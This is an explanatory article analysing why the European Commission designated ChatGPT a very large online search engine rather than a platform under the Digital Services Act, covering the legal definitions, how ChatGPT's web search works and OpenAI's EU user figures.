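# Why the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine and not a platform under the Digital Services Act

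## The decision and the law behind it

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's general law on online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or help people find information that others supply. Its heaviest duties apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has formally named as "very large". On 31 August 2026 the Commission named ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The same day it named the discussion forum Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms (VLOPs). The two categories now contain 28 services, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first chatbot among them. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the company legally responsible for it and the entity listed in the Commission's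 register, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

At first sight, ChatGPT fits neither category well, because the law is about services that handle other people's writing. Until that Monday, the only very large search engines on the Commission's list were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* dates their listing to 25 April 2023, in the Commission's first round of decisions. Google and Bing became known for pointing users to pages that other people wrote, while ChatGPT composes its own answers, often without consulting a web page. But a private exchange with a chatbot does not look much like an online platform either, since that category covers social networks and marketplaces, where users publish things for other users to see. The choice may also affect OpenAI's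 liability. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, published on 4 September, argued that the platform label would have given the company protection from it.

### Which services the law covers

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, keeps a set of liability exemptions from a directive of 2000. Under these exemptions, an intermediary is not liable for its users' illegal content as long as it meets certain conditions. The act also adds duties of care, which vary with the kind of service and its size.

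All of this applies only to an "intermediary service". Article 2 excludes every other service, even one that reaches its customers by way of an intermediary. Article 3 then recognises three basic types:

- A **mere conduit** transmits information that a user provides over a communication network, or gives access to such a network. Internet exchange points, virtual private networks and internet telephony belong here.
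- A **caching** service also transmits users' information, and stores it automatically and temporarily for the sole purpose of passing it on more efficiently. The standard example is a content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages close to the people who request them.
- A **hosting** service stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. Cloud storage, web hosting and file sharing are hosting.

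A service's type under the DSA depends solely on what it technically does. The legislators added in the introductory recitals that these functions may change over time and that authorities should assess them case by case. They also wrote that one company may offer several types of service at once or build an intermediary service into something larger. The DSA can therefore accommodate a product that mixes functions, as ChatGPT does.

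Apart from bare access to a network, the DSA's definitions of a conduit, a cache and a host all depend on information that a user of the service supplied. Prompts and uploaded documents are such information, but ChatGPT's answers are much harder to describe that way because OpenAI's model produces them. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, raised this point ten months before the decision. Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, reported that Barata found a designation "a bit surprising" because ChatGPT did not seem to be any of the three. If ChatGPT were none of them, the DSA would not apply to it at all, and the Commission would have had no category to choose.

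An online platform is a type of hosting service that, at a user's request, stores information and disseminates it to the public. An online search engine is "an intermediary service" through which users can search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and Article 3 does not assign it to any of the three types of intermediary service (conduit, caching or hosting). Recital 28 lists search engines among the services that can enjoy the liability exemptions "to the extent that" they qualify as one of these types, but leaves open whether, and when, they do.

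That gap helps to explain why the search engine category was easier for the Commission to use. To class ChatGPT as a platform, the Commission would have had to show that it hosts users' information and spreads it to the public. A search engine has to search the web and be an intermediary service, but that service can be of any kind. ChatGPT must still fit one of the kinds, and the Commission did not name one in its press release.

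The DSA places some duties on every intermediary and more on hosting services and platforms. A separate section adds further duties for very large platforms and search engines, which must assess and then reduce the "systemic risks" arising from their design and use. These are harms on the scale of a whole society, such as damage to elections, minors or fundamental rights.

According to the European Commission's press release, the general obligations for search engines already applied to ChatGPT before August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, date this treatment to 2024 and find it in both the Commission's practice and OpenAI's transparency reports. This history makes the decision less surprising, but it is only modest evidence that the search engine label is legally right. A company may prefer to report under a doubtful heading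 rather than risk a breach, and an understanding between a company and its regulator does not settle what Article 3 means.

### How designation works

Under Article 33 of the DSA, the extra layer of rules applies to a platform or search engine that has at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU and that the Commission has designated by decision. An active recipient is roughly a user, but the test for who counts differs between platforms and search engines. The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5%.

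Before deciding, the Commission consults the member state where the provider is established, or takes account of information from that state's regulator. It may rely on the user numbers the provider reports, figures it has requested, or any other information it has. It can also designate a provider that has failed to report its numbers. If the Commission relies on anything other than the reported numbers, it must give the provider ten working days to comment on its preliminary findings. For ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, it could cite numbers the companies had declared.

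Once a service has crossed the threshold, the Commission has little discretion. Under Article 33, it "shall" adopt the decision to designate the service, and it must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the example of Stripchat, whose designation the Commission ended in May 2025.

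Article 33 applies to services that already count as platforms or search engines, and it contains no test for choosing between the two. That choice depends on the definitions in Article 3. OpenAI's user numbers could therefore show only that ChatGPT was very large, not which category it belonged to.

The additional duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. It notified OpenAI at the end of August 2026, so the duties begin around the turn of the year. The Commission gives the date as "by January 2027". Some early reports, including The Next Web's, put the deadline at the end of November, a month too soon. As of early December 2026, OpenAI is still in its preparation period.

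Designation also means that the Commission itself supervises the service, together with a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. For ChatGPT this is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland. The Commission gains powers to investigate the functions behind the designated service and, "where applicable, any related system". That phrase could matter a good deal for ChatGPT because its search and chat features share an interface.

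### From a user figure to a decision

The process began on 22 October 2025, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had an average of 120.4 million monthly active users in the EU. The figure, covered at the time in Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, was far above the threshold and included only use of the feature that retrieves live information from the web.

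The Commission first told Jahangir that it was assessing the information, and that a large language model (the kind of AI system that generates ChatGPT's text) could fall under the DSA if it formed part of a designated service. Grok fits that description because it is built into the social network X, which the Commission had designated years before. ChatGPT's model was not part of any designated service, so the Commission would first have to decide whether to designate the search feature or the chatbot as a whole.

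By February 2026 the Commission's thinking was more settled. In a written answer to members of the European Parliament dated 2 February, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission aimed to finish the procedure in the first quarter of the year, without prejudging the result. Stieffatre reported this in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* and also quoted an unnamed Commission source, who said ChatGPT was "like a search engine" because it can send a user to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The argument is thin and comes from an anonymous official, but it is one of the few accounts of how the Commission compared the options.

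The Commission made no decision in the first quarter, and on 10 April it confirmed that it was still analysing whether ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), published that day, carries a correction because its opening paragraph first said "platform". Headlines at the time also mixed up the two terms, often because writers used "very large online platform" as a loose name for the whole top tier.

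At the end of July, Bloomberg reported a plan to designate ChatGPT's search function as soon as August. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, then told Reuters that a designation was "definitely possible" and could "come sooner or later". *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026) relayed both reports. The Commission made the decision on 31 August, a little over ten months after OpenAI's figure and five months after the end of the quarter that Virkkunen had named. Its announcement referred to designating "ChatGPT", whereas Bloomberg's source had mentioned only the search function.

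The Next Web took the length of the process as a sign of how hard the classification was. This is plausible, since the user numbers were never close to the threshold. But the Commission has not explained the delay, and it also had US pressure to weigh. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* noted that the US government was pressing the EU throughout this period over its treatment of American technology companies.

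### What the Commission has made public

In two sentences of its press release, the European Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is hence a "hybrid service" that falls into the law's search engine category. Article 3 does not define a hybrid service, and the Commission did not explain why a product should count as a search engine when searching the web is only one of many things it can do. Nor did it address whether a composed answer is a search "result", or how far the designation covers conversations where no search takes place. By contrast, it classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because users of both can disseminate third-party content to the public, a reason that closely follows the legal definition of a platform.

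The full decision presumably deals with some of this. The Next Web, which had not seen it, reported on 4 September that without the text, experts found it difficult to tell exactly what OpenAI must do. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote only that the decision "does not appear to" separate ChatGPT's functions from one another, in a piece published the same day. Article 33 requires the Commission to publish the list of designated services in the EU's Official Journal, but does not require it to publish its reasons.

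Web searches in early December 2026 found no published text of the decision, no formal request for information from the Commission to OpenAI under the new designation, and no legal challenge by OpenAI at the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases. The searches could have missed a request that was not publicized or a case that has so far appeared only in the court's register.

OpenAI has given no public hint of a lawsuit. A spokesperson said that the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times. The Next Web remarked on the day of the decision that any of the three companies would look strange contesting a classification that rested largely on its own user figures. That is true of the threshold but much less true of the category, which a company could dispute while accepting every number. Google has challenged in court the Commission's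 refusal to recategorise its Shopping service, but it did so to clarify how user numbers are calculated, as MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026) reported in June. The case is one of several about the 45 million threshold. The Commission had no court ruling on the category of a chatbot to guide its decision. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which favours the search engine label, acknowledged in February that no court had yet interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI.

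## What counts as an online search engine, and how ChatGPT fits

No court had ruled on how Article 3(j) of the DSA applies to a chatbot, so the Commission had to work it out itself. Its published reasoning is two sentences long, and the only fact in it that bears on the definition is that ChatGPT can search the web. From this, the Commission directly concluded that "ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

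Most of the steps in between are easy to reconstruct from the law and OpenAI's documentation. They are convincing when ChatGPT runs a search, but much weaker when the model answers from its training alone.

### The wording of Article 3(j)

Commentators often quote the definition loosely, so the official text is the place to start. As the European Union enacted it, the definition has five elements:

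- The service is "an intermediary service".
- It lets users "input queries in order to perform searches".
- The searches cover "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language.
- A query can be on any subject, and can be a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input".
- The results can come "in any format", as long as users can find information there that relates to what they asked for.

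*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) presents its definition of an online search engine as a quotation but leaves out the words about inputting queries. The omission matters because the official wording focuses on what the user types or says, which makes it easier to apply to a product whose software decides what to look up. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, in their Verfassungsblog article, treat Article 3(j) as the definition of a *very large* search engine, but the size criterion appears only in Article 33. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the correct wording in its report, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

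Article 3(j) does not require a search engine to own an index, show a list of links, do a minimum amount of searching or have search as its main purpose. The definition of an online platform, by contrast, excludes services that spread users' content to the public only as a "minor and purely ancillary feature". The legislators wrote no such exception for search engines, so a product can do many other things and still meet the definition. This is probably the best textual support for the Commission's use of the word "hybrid".

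The intermediary element is the most doubtful one, since ChatGPT writes its own text. The other four depend on how its search feature works.

### How ChatGPT search works

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can select Search from a menu before sending the question. Users can also have ChatGPT redo an answer with web results. Search is open to everyone, including people who have not signed in, and it works in spoken conversations. A Chrome extension makes ChatGPT the browser's default search engine, so that words typed into the address bar start a conversation. These features fit the part of the definition about users inputting queries, and a spoken question is a "voice request".

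The model then turns the prompt into search queries. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". It may also add the user's approximate location or something it has saved about them. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in that city. Users can ask about any subject, as Article 3(j) requires.

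Next the system fetches pages. OpenAI also sells web search to software developers for use in their own products, and its documentation lists three actions the model can take: run a search, open a page, and search within a page. Some models refine their searches as they read. ChatGPT's internal version may differ in detail, but the CCR8 example follows the same pattern.

Some of the pages come from OpenAI, which runs a crawler (a program that visits websites and collects their contents) and keeps its own index. Others come from outside companies. For two months, until about 21 July 2026, ChatGPT's servers labelled each web result with the system that fetched it, and outsiders could read the labels. Resoneo, a French search consultancy, collected 1,249 answers that July and found that OpenAI's index supplied most of the results for free accounts, according to Search Engine Journal. But for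 paid accounts in "thinking" mode, about 75% of 16,407 results came from scraping Google, which means copying its results automatically, and about 24% came from OpenAI's index.

Rudzki, in *ChatGPT built its own search index*, counted at least eight outside suppliers, including Yelp, TripAdvisor and a Microsoft service. Resoneo and Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, both make their money from companies that want to be visible in search, and their numbers have become much harder to check since OpenAI removed the labels. Still, the two investigations agree that ChatGPT draws on both its own index and Google's results. Together these cover about as much of the web as a search engine can be expected to, which is enough to meet the Act's wording, "in principle, all websites".

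Finally, the model writes an answer, usually with links to the pages it used. Users can click a link to check the source, or open a panel that lists the cited pages and other relevant ones. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model often consults more pages than it cites. The answer and its links are the "results" that ChatGPT returns.

### How often ChatGPT searches

The newest large measurement comes from Semrush, which sells search marketing software. *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* (Goodwin, April 2026) reports that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. Semrush based these figures on more than a billion lines of American browsing records from October 2024 to February 2026. Semrush also owns the publication Goodwin writes for, so the article is not independent confirmation.

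Lorente and Gardhouse relied on the 46% figure, which they took from a 2025 source and once restated as "at least 46 percent". By Semrush's numbers, the share has since dropped by a quarter. MediaPost quoted Semrush's finding that the share of sessions with search had ranged from 15% to 66.3% and had fallen every month from November 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI released several models during the study, and each may have changed how readily ChatGPT searches.

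Whether ChatGPT searches also depends on the question. For its *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, the software vendor cloro ran 100 prompts in ten countries in August 2026 without forcing ChatGPT to search, and got 634 usable answers. ChatGPT had searched for 268 of the 310 answers to commercial prompts (86.5%), but for only 3 of the 324 answers to informational ones (0.9%). A hundred invented prompts cannot represent what people really ask, but such a wide gap helps explain why published estimates disagree. cloro also listed Similarweb's estimate that 7% of American responses carry citations, and a figure of 31% from the agency Nectiv for a mixed set of prompts.

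None of these numbers is specific to the EU. Together they suggest that ChatGPT searched the web for about a third of American queries in early 2026, though the true share could be much higher or lower. The share hardly matters for the definition, because Article 3(j) sets no minimum. Even at 7%, ChatGPT would still let its users search the web. The figures matter more for what they imply about the other conversations, in which the model answers without looking anything up.

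### The case for the label

In 2023, Vermeulen and Lemoine made the simplest argument for classing ChatGPT as a search engine. They recalled after the decision that they had pointed to the phrase "in principle, all websites" when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. Their argument depends on that access, which OpenAI has since given to every user, and not on a theory about what search is for. It would not apply to a chatbot that cannot reach the web.

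A later EU law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, supports the same reading. Its introductory recital 119 describes ChatGPT search almost exactly. In the passage that Lorente and Gardhouse quote, AI systems may provide online search engines "to the extent that" a chatbot "performs searches of, in principle, all websites", adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". So the legislators thought that a chatbot could be a search engine, even if it gave one composed answer instead of a list.

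Recital 119 has modest legal force, because a recital helps to explain a law but does not create rules, and this one belongs to a different law from the one it interprets. But the European Parliament and the Council adopted both laws, two years apart, and the recital is the closest thing to an official reading of Article 3(j) for chatbots. Its supporters tend to overlook the words "to the extent that", which tie the search engine label to a chatbot's searching and give no support for extending it to everything else the chatbot does.

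Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi go further, defending a functional reading in Verfassungsblog based on what a service does for its users, regardless of its technical design. A traditional search engine ranks pages for the user to read, while a chatbot scans the pages first and gives an answer, which is a shortcut to the same information. They cite the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X €120 million, in which it put substance over form when deciding who counted as the "provider" of the service. They also cite economic evidence, including research by the company TollBit that put chatbots' click-through rates 95.7% below those of traditional search. On this view, chatbots are replacing search engines and taking visitors away from the publishers whose work they summarise.

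Their reading of "any format" is persuasive, but the rest of their argument is less so. As they describe it, the X decision was about who provides a service, not which category the service belongs to. Designation under Article 33 depends on category and size, and the duty to assess systemic risks comes only afterwards. They treat systemic risk as a condition of designation, and so use the harm to publishers as evidence for the search engine label. That harm may be a good reason to apply the strictest rules to ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT searches websites.

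Supporters of the label also argue that the DSA is technology neutral. Recital 4 of the act uses that phrase, with the aim of stimulating innovation rather than hampering it. Neutrality is a good reason to ignore the difference between a ranking algorithm and a language model when both search the web, but it does not justify dropping an element of the definition.

### Objections to the label

The words "in any format" largely meet the most obvious objection, that ChatGPT gives answers and a search engine gives links. ChatGPT also supplies links. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their results and are still search engines. If a written answer did not count as a result, part of what Google shows would not count either. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw such a summary were almost half as likely to click through to another website.

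A harder version of the objection concerns where the text comes from. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, accepted that a summary can be a search result, but found it difficult to draw the line between compiling other people's content and doing something closer to editorial work. An answer may contain a claim that appears on none of the pages ChatGPT consulted, because the model drew on its training or made a mistake. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incorrect and advises users to open the source. Calling such a claim a search result is a stretch, but Article 3(j) requires only that users can find related information in the results, which may also contain other material. The objection therefore casts more doubt on whether ChatGPT is an intermediary than on whether it searches.

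ChatGPT's reliance on other companies' indexes is a weak argument against classing it as a search engine. This part of Article 3(j) requires only that users can search the web, and they could do that even on a service that licensed all its results from Google. The word "indexed" appears in the DSA's separate definition of a search engine's active recipients, where it affects who counts as a user.

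OpenAI has also been trying to reduce this reliance for years. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the American antitrust case against Google. According to Rudzki's account, OpenAI began building its own index in 2023 and aimed to answer 80% of queries from it by the end of that year. Turley also said that even with full access to Google's index data, OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether it could reach 100%.

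The phrase "in principle" in "in principle, all websites" must allow for some gaps, because otherwise no service would be a search engine. Website owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT search with robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to crawlers. OpenAI states in its guide for site owners that a site which blocks its search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although it can still appear as a navigational link. The robots.txt rules may not apply when a user's question leads ChatGPT to visit a particular page. Google also lets owners exclude their pages, and it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to a figure that Lorente and Gardhouse quote.

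It is less clear how the definition applies when the model starts the search, as it often does. People go to Google to search, but someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a birthday party may not be thinking about the web when the model looks up a bowling alley's opening hours. Semrush found that 65% to 85% of prompts do not match the keywords that people use in search engines. If "in order to perform searches" in Article 3(j) describes the user's purpose, many prompts are not the kind of query it covers.

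The phrase is better read as describing what the service allows. Anyone can select Search in ChatGPT and type a query to search the web, so the service meets the definition even if most people rarely do this. ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts is not a serious problem either, since the search is still "on the basis of" what the user entered. The objection is stronger against treating every ChatGPT conversation as use of a search engine, but that concerns how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, not the choice of category.

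### Chatbots with no web search, or a narrow one

Search is not always available in ChatGPT. An employer that manages its staff's accounts can turn it off, for example. Semrush estimates that about two-thirds of queries in early 2026 did not trigger a search even though the feature was available.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT counts as a search engine even when it consults no websites. Training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and the model draws on that stored knowledge to answer questions. They cite a 2024 study by Hernandez and colleagues, which found that for many factual relations, a simple mathematical operation (a linear transformation) on the model's internal representations comes close to retrieving the fact. On this view, the parameters serve as an index, and the user gets the same thing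 as from a search. Lorente and Gardhouse say it would be "overly formalist" to exclude ChatGPT because it consults no websites.

This argument is unconvincing as a reading of Article 3(j), because the definition requires searches of websites and a model that answers from its parameters does not search any. An index records which page contains what, whereas Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the knowledge in a trained model "can no longer be attributed to specific sources". The argument has some merit as a description of what users get, particularly as cloro's test suggests that ChatGPT answers most informational questions from its parameters.

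Recital 119 of the AI Act also counts against Lorente and Gardhouse's view, because it distinguishes between a chatbot's existing knowledge and the search results that it adds. The Commission's brief reasoning counts against it too, since the only search-engine-like feature it mentions is "searching the web". If their view were right, ChatGPT would have been a search engine from its release in November 2022, almost two years before OpenAI launched the search feature, but a chatbot with no web search is very unlikely to fall under Article 3(j).

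ChatGPT can search stored copies of web pages as well as live ones. Rudzki tested a "lockdown" setting in which ChatGPT cannot visit live pages, and found that it could still return the content of several sites from a cache. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can similarly restrict it to stored results. This is still searching, because the system looks up copies of particular pages, much as Google answers queries from an index it has built in advance. When ChatGPT gives a plain answer, it does not look up any pages, live or stored.

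A bot that searches a single database also falls outside the definition, because it does not search "in principle, all websites". OpenAI lets developers limit a search to as many as 100 chosen websites, and its documentation gives the example of a tool that searches only five medical sources, including PubMed and the World Health Organization. Such a tool would search the web and write answers with links, as ChatGPT does, but it would fall outside the definition for the same reason. So would a shop's assistant that searches only the shop's catalogue, and the separate function in ChatGPT's sidebar that searches a user's own chats and files. Developers can also block up to 100 websites and leave the rest of the web open, and a tool built that way would probably still count as a search engine. The only narrowing that Article 3(j) expressly accepts is by language. An assistant that searches a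 closed list of several thousand news sites would be a closer call, though it still would not search all websites.

Other general-purpose assistants are easier to classify. Nothing in the Commission's two sentences is specific to OpenAI, and Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi discuss Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT. Any chatbot that takes questions on all subjects, searches the open web and writes up what it finds fits the label as well as ChatGPT does. A chatbot below the user threshold would have only the general obligations.

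The Commission's reasoning may cover more services than it would like. Since Article 3(j) has no exception for minor features, a travel app or a word processor that adds an unrestricted web search could also become an online search engine. The Commission gave no indication in its press release of which such services it would exclude. A company challenging the label could argue that this reading is too broad, and that a service should count as a search engine only if search is central to it. That argument would probably not help OpenAI, because it promotes ChatGPT as a replacement for the browser's default search engine.

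### Chatbots and Google's search data

The Commission had already dealt with web-searching chatbots under another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies, or gatekeepers, to keep markets open to their rivals. In April 2026 the Commission proposed under the DMA that Google should share search data with competitors, and the binding version followed in July. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026), chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet the DMA's definition of an online search engine.

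So the Commission had accepted, weeks before it designated ChatGPT, that a chatbot could legally be a search engine. The July decision does not settle whether ChatGPT is one, because a chatbot gets access to Google's search data only if it meets the definition. But the decision does affect OpenAI's incentives. According to Rudzki, Turley testified that OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with search data from suppliers other than Google, and that Google had turned down an offer to work together. Google's data would presumably be valuable to OpenAI, but to get it under the DMA, OpenAI would have to maintain that ChatGPT is a search engine, which would make it awkward to argue the opposite before the EU's courts in a DSA case.

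OpenAI could agree that ChatGPT searches the web, ask for Google's data under the DMA on that basis, and still argue that the DSA does not apply to a service that writes its own answers. Holding both positions would be awkward but possible, because the two laws define a search engine slightly differently. The DMA takes its definition from a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards business users of online services. The wording matches Article 3(j) of the DSA almost exactly, except that it begins with "a digital service" where the DSA has "an intermediary service".

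## How ChatGPT's EU users were counted against the threshold

A search engine must average at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU to count as very large. Since 17 February 2023, Article 24(2) has required providers of online platforms and search engines to calculate their own average over the past six months and publish it at least twice a year on a public part of their website or app. They do not have to send it to the Commission unless the Commission or a national regulator asks.

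The threshold has stayed at 45 million users since the DSA became law, because the EU's population would have to change by 5% before it could move. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found that the population had grown by only 2.7 million since 2020, well under 1%. The Commission published the report in November 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold. It concluded that the threshold was "well calibrated" to catch services that could do society-wide harm. Part of its evidence was that it had designated more services, and more kinds of service, than it expected when it proposed the law. This suggests that the threshold is low enough to catch a substantial number of services, but not that 45 million separates risky services from harmless ones better than 30 or 60 million would.

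### Who counts as an active recipient

The DSA has a different test for each category. In the text that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted, the definitions in Article 3 and the explanation in recital 77 compare as follows:

| | Online platform (Article 3(p)) | Online search engine (Article 3(q)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone who asks the platform to host information, or who sees or hears information that it hosts and disseminates | Anyone who submits a query and then sees "information indexed and presented" on the interface |
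| Visitors who only look | Count | Do not count until they submit a query |
| People who supply the content | Count, for example sellers on a marketplace | Owners of indexed websites do not count |

Someone who opens a public Facebook page and leaves at once is an active recipient of Facebook, but ten Thije and van Hoboken explain in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* that opening Google's home page and leaving does not make someone an active recipient of Google Search. A person can be an active recipient of either service without having an account.

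Under recital 77, a provider should count each person once "where possible", even if that person uses both the website and the app. But the DSA does not require providers to track people to do this, and it lets them leave out bots only if they can do so without extra tracking. The count can therefore include bots and count the same person more than once. Ten Thije and van Hoboken calculated that if a service cannot recognise the same person on a phone and a computer, about 22 million people with two devices each are enough to reach the threshold.

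The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) limits the count for search engines to people who "actively submit a query" and then see indexed content. This guidance is not binding, even on the Commission. The DSA also allows the Commission to set a binding method in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission had not done so when OpenAI began publishing figures, so OpenAI had to work out for itself how to apply the definition to a chatbot.

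### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT search

OpenAI has published five figures so far:

| Six months to | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Growth on the previous figure | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | – | 0.2 |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 times | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 times | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3 times | 3.5 |
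| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2 times | 4.1 |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* cites a screenshot, archived in January 2025, that shows the first figure. This figure is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI launched ChatGPT search under that name in October 2024, the last month of the period, so the average presumably includes people who used earlier web-browsing features. The first two periods also overlap by a month, so the 3.7-fold growth took five months, not six. Neither problem affects the designation, because both figures are below the threshold.

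ChatGPT then went from 3.7 million below the threshold to 75 million above it in one reporting cycle. Six-month averages lag behind a service growing this fast, and ChatGPT had probably passed 45 million users in individual months by the spring of 2025, well before the published average did. Under Recital 78, the Commission or the national regulator should be able to ask a fast-growing service for more frequent figures, so that they can tell when it becomes very large.

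OpenAI's latest figure when the Commission made its decision was 159.1 million users. If only 29% of them had been valid, the total would have been 46.1 million, still above the threshold. If OpenAI had counted every person three times, the true number would still have been 53 million.

Some people were probably counted more than once, because ChatGPT search can be used without signing in and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page does not explain how the company recognises repeat visitors. Google reported 355.7 million signed-in and 424.4 million signed-out recipients of its search engine. Together these come to about 780 million, far more than the EU's population of around 450 million, so many people must appear in both figures. Goodwin, in *ChatGPT search has 41 million average monthly users in EU*, used the combined total to conclude that Google Search was nearly 20 times bigger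 than ChatGPT search. Even double counting on the scale of Google's would not have brought ChatGPT below the threshold.

Reddit's and Roblox's user counts were much closer to the threshold than ChatGPT's. The Commission's list of designated services gives 57.2 million users for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, according to PPC Land, and Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) reports the same numbers. The Next Web gave roughly 48 million for Roblox, which does not match the list. Roblox would fall below the threshold if 4% of its counted users were duplicates or bots. The share would have to be about 22% for Reddit and about 72% for ChatGPT.

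All these numbers come from the companies themselves. PPC Land reports a caveat on the Commission's list that publishing a figure does not mean the Commission has accepted the method behind it. The method could decide whether Roblox stays designated, but it would have to be very wrong to affect ChatGPT's designation.

### What the figures include

OpenAI's figures cover only "ChatGPT search (i.e. our online search features)". Press reports often omit this restriction. The Next Web, for example, wrote that ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly active users. The Commission's list also puts the number next to the name "ChatGPT". Vermeulen and Lemoine are more careful, calling the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's user base in the EU. The size of that share is unknown because OpenAI's DSA page doesn't give a total for all ChatGPT users in the EU.

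The search figure counts each person who sees the results of at least one search in a month, however many other conversations they have. The number of search users can therefore be very large even though ChatGPT may search the web for only about a third of queries.

The Commission also counted users of a single feature when it designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform in January 2026. PPC Land reports that the Commission based the designation on 51.7 million users of Channels, WhatsApp's broadcasting feature. The count excluded private messages.

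To designate ChatGPT as a platform, the Commission would have needed a different user count from the one OpenAI published. Lorente and Gardhouse consider custom GPTs to be the feature most like a platform. These are versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can share, but Lorente and Gardhouse note that the number of people who use them is unknown. The Commission could have requested a figure or relied on other information, but OpenAI's published number was ready to use only if the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. This may have made that label more convenient, but it isn't evidence that the label is correct.

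### Whether searches by ChatGPT make a user count

The words "indexed and presented" in Article 3(q) fit ChatGPT's live search well, because ChatGPT usually shows links to the indexed pages it has used. Some of those pages come from outside search providers, but the article does not require a search engine to own its index. Even if the model's paraphrase does not count as presenting indexed information, the links and the panel of sources come from the index.

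The wording of Article 3(q) is a poor fit for answers the model writes from its training alone, because the model looks up no pages and the user sees no indexed information. On the natural reading, a person who had only such conversations in a given month is not an active recipient, and OpenAI is right to count only search users.

It is less clear whether to count people who never asked for a search. ChatGPT often searches without being asked, and the guidance refers to users who "actively" submit a query. Ten Thije and van Hoboken raised a similar problem about autocomplete, the suggestions that appear while someone is typing into a search box. From the user's point of view, pressing enter submits the query, but technically each keystroke already sends data to the search engine. They concluded that the DSA does not settle which view is correct.

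If only people who meant to search the web counted, OpenAI's figure would be too high, perhaps by a lot, though the company has not published a breakdown. This is the only reading that might bring ChatGPT near 45 million, but it is not very persuasive. Article 3(q) requires a query, not an intention to search the web, and the user does write and send the prompt behind the search. The word "actively" appears only in the guidance, where it seems to exclude people who merely visit the page. Even on the narrower reading, ChatGPT would fall below 45 million only if more than 70% of the 159.1 million were people who did not search on purpose in an average month.

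### The argument for counting everyone

Lorente and Gardhouse argue instead for counting every ChatGPT user, mainly because search is available to everyone and ChatGPT triggers it automatically, so nobody can reliably separate users who search from those who chat. They also rely on recital 119 of the AI Act. For a version of ChatGPT without internet access, they argue that the model's parameters work like an index.

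OpenAI knows which prompts lead to a search because its own systems run the searches, though users may indeed not know in advance. It has also published a separate number for search since the first figure in the series. Under Article 3(q), having access to a search engine is not enough to be counted, since otherwise everyone who opened Google's home page would count.

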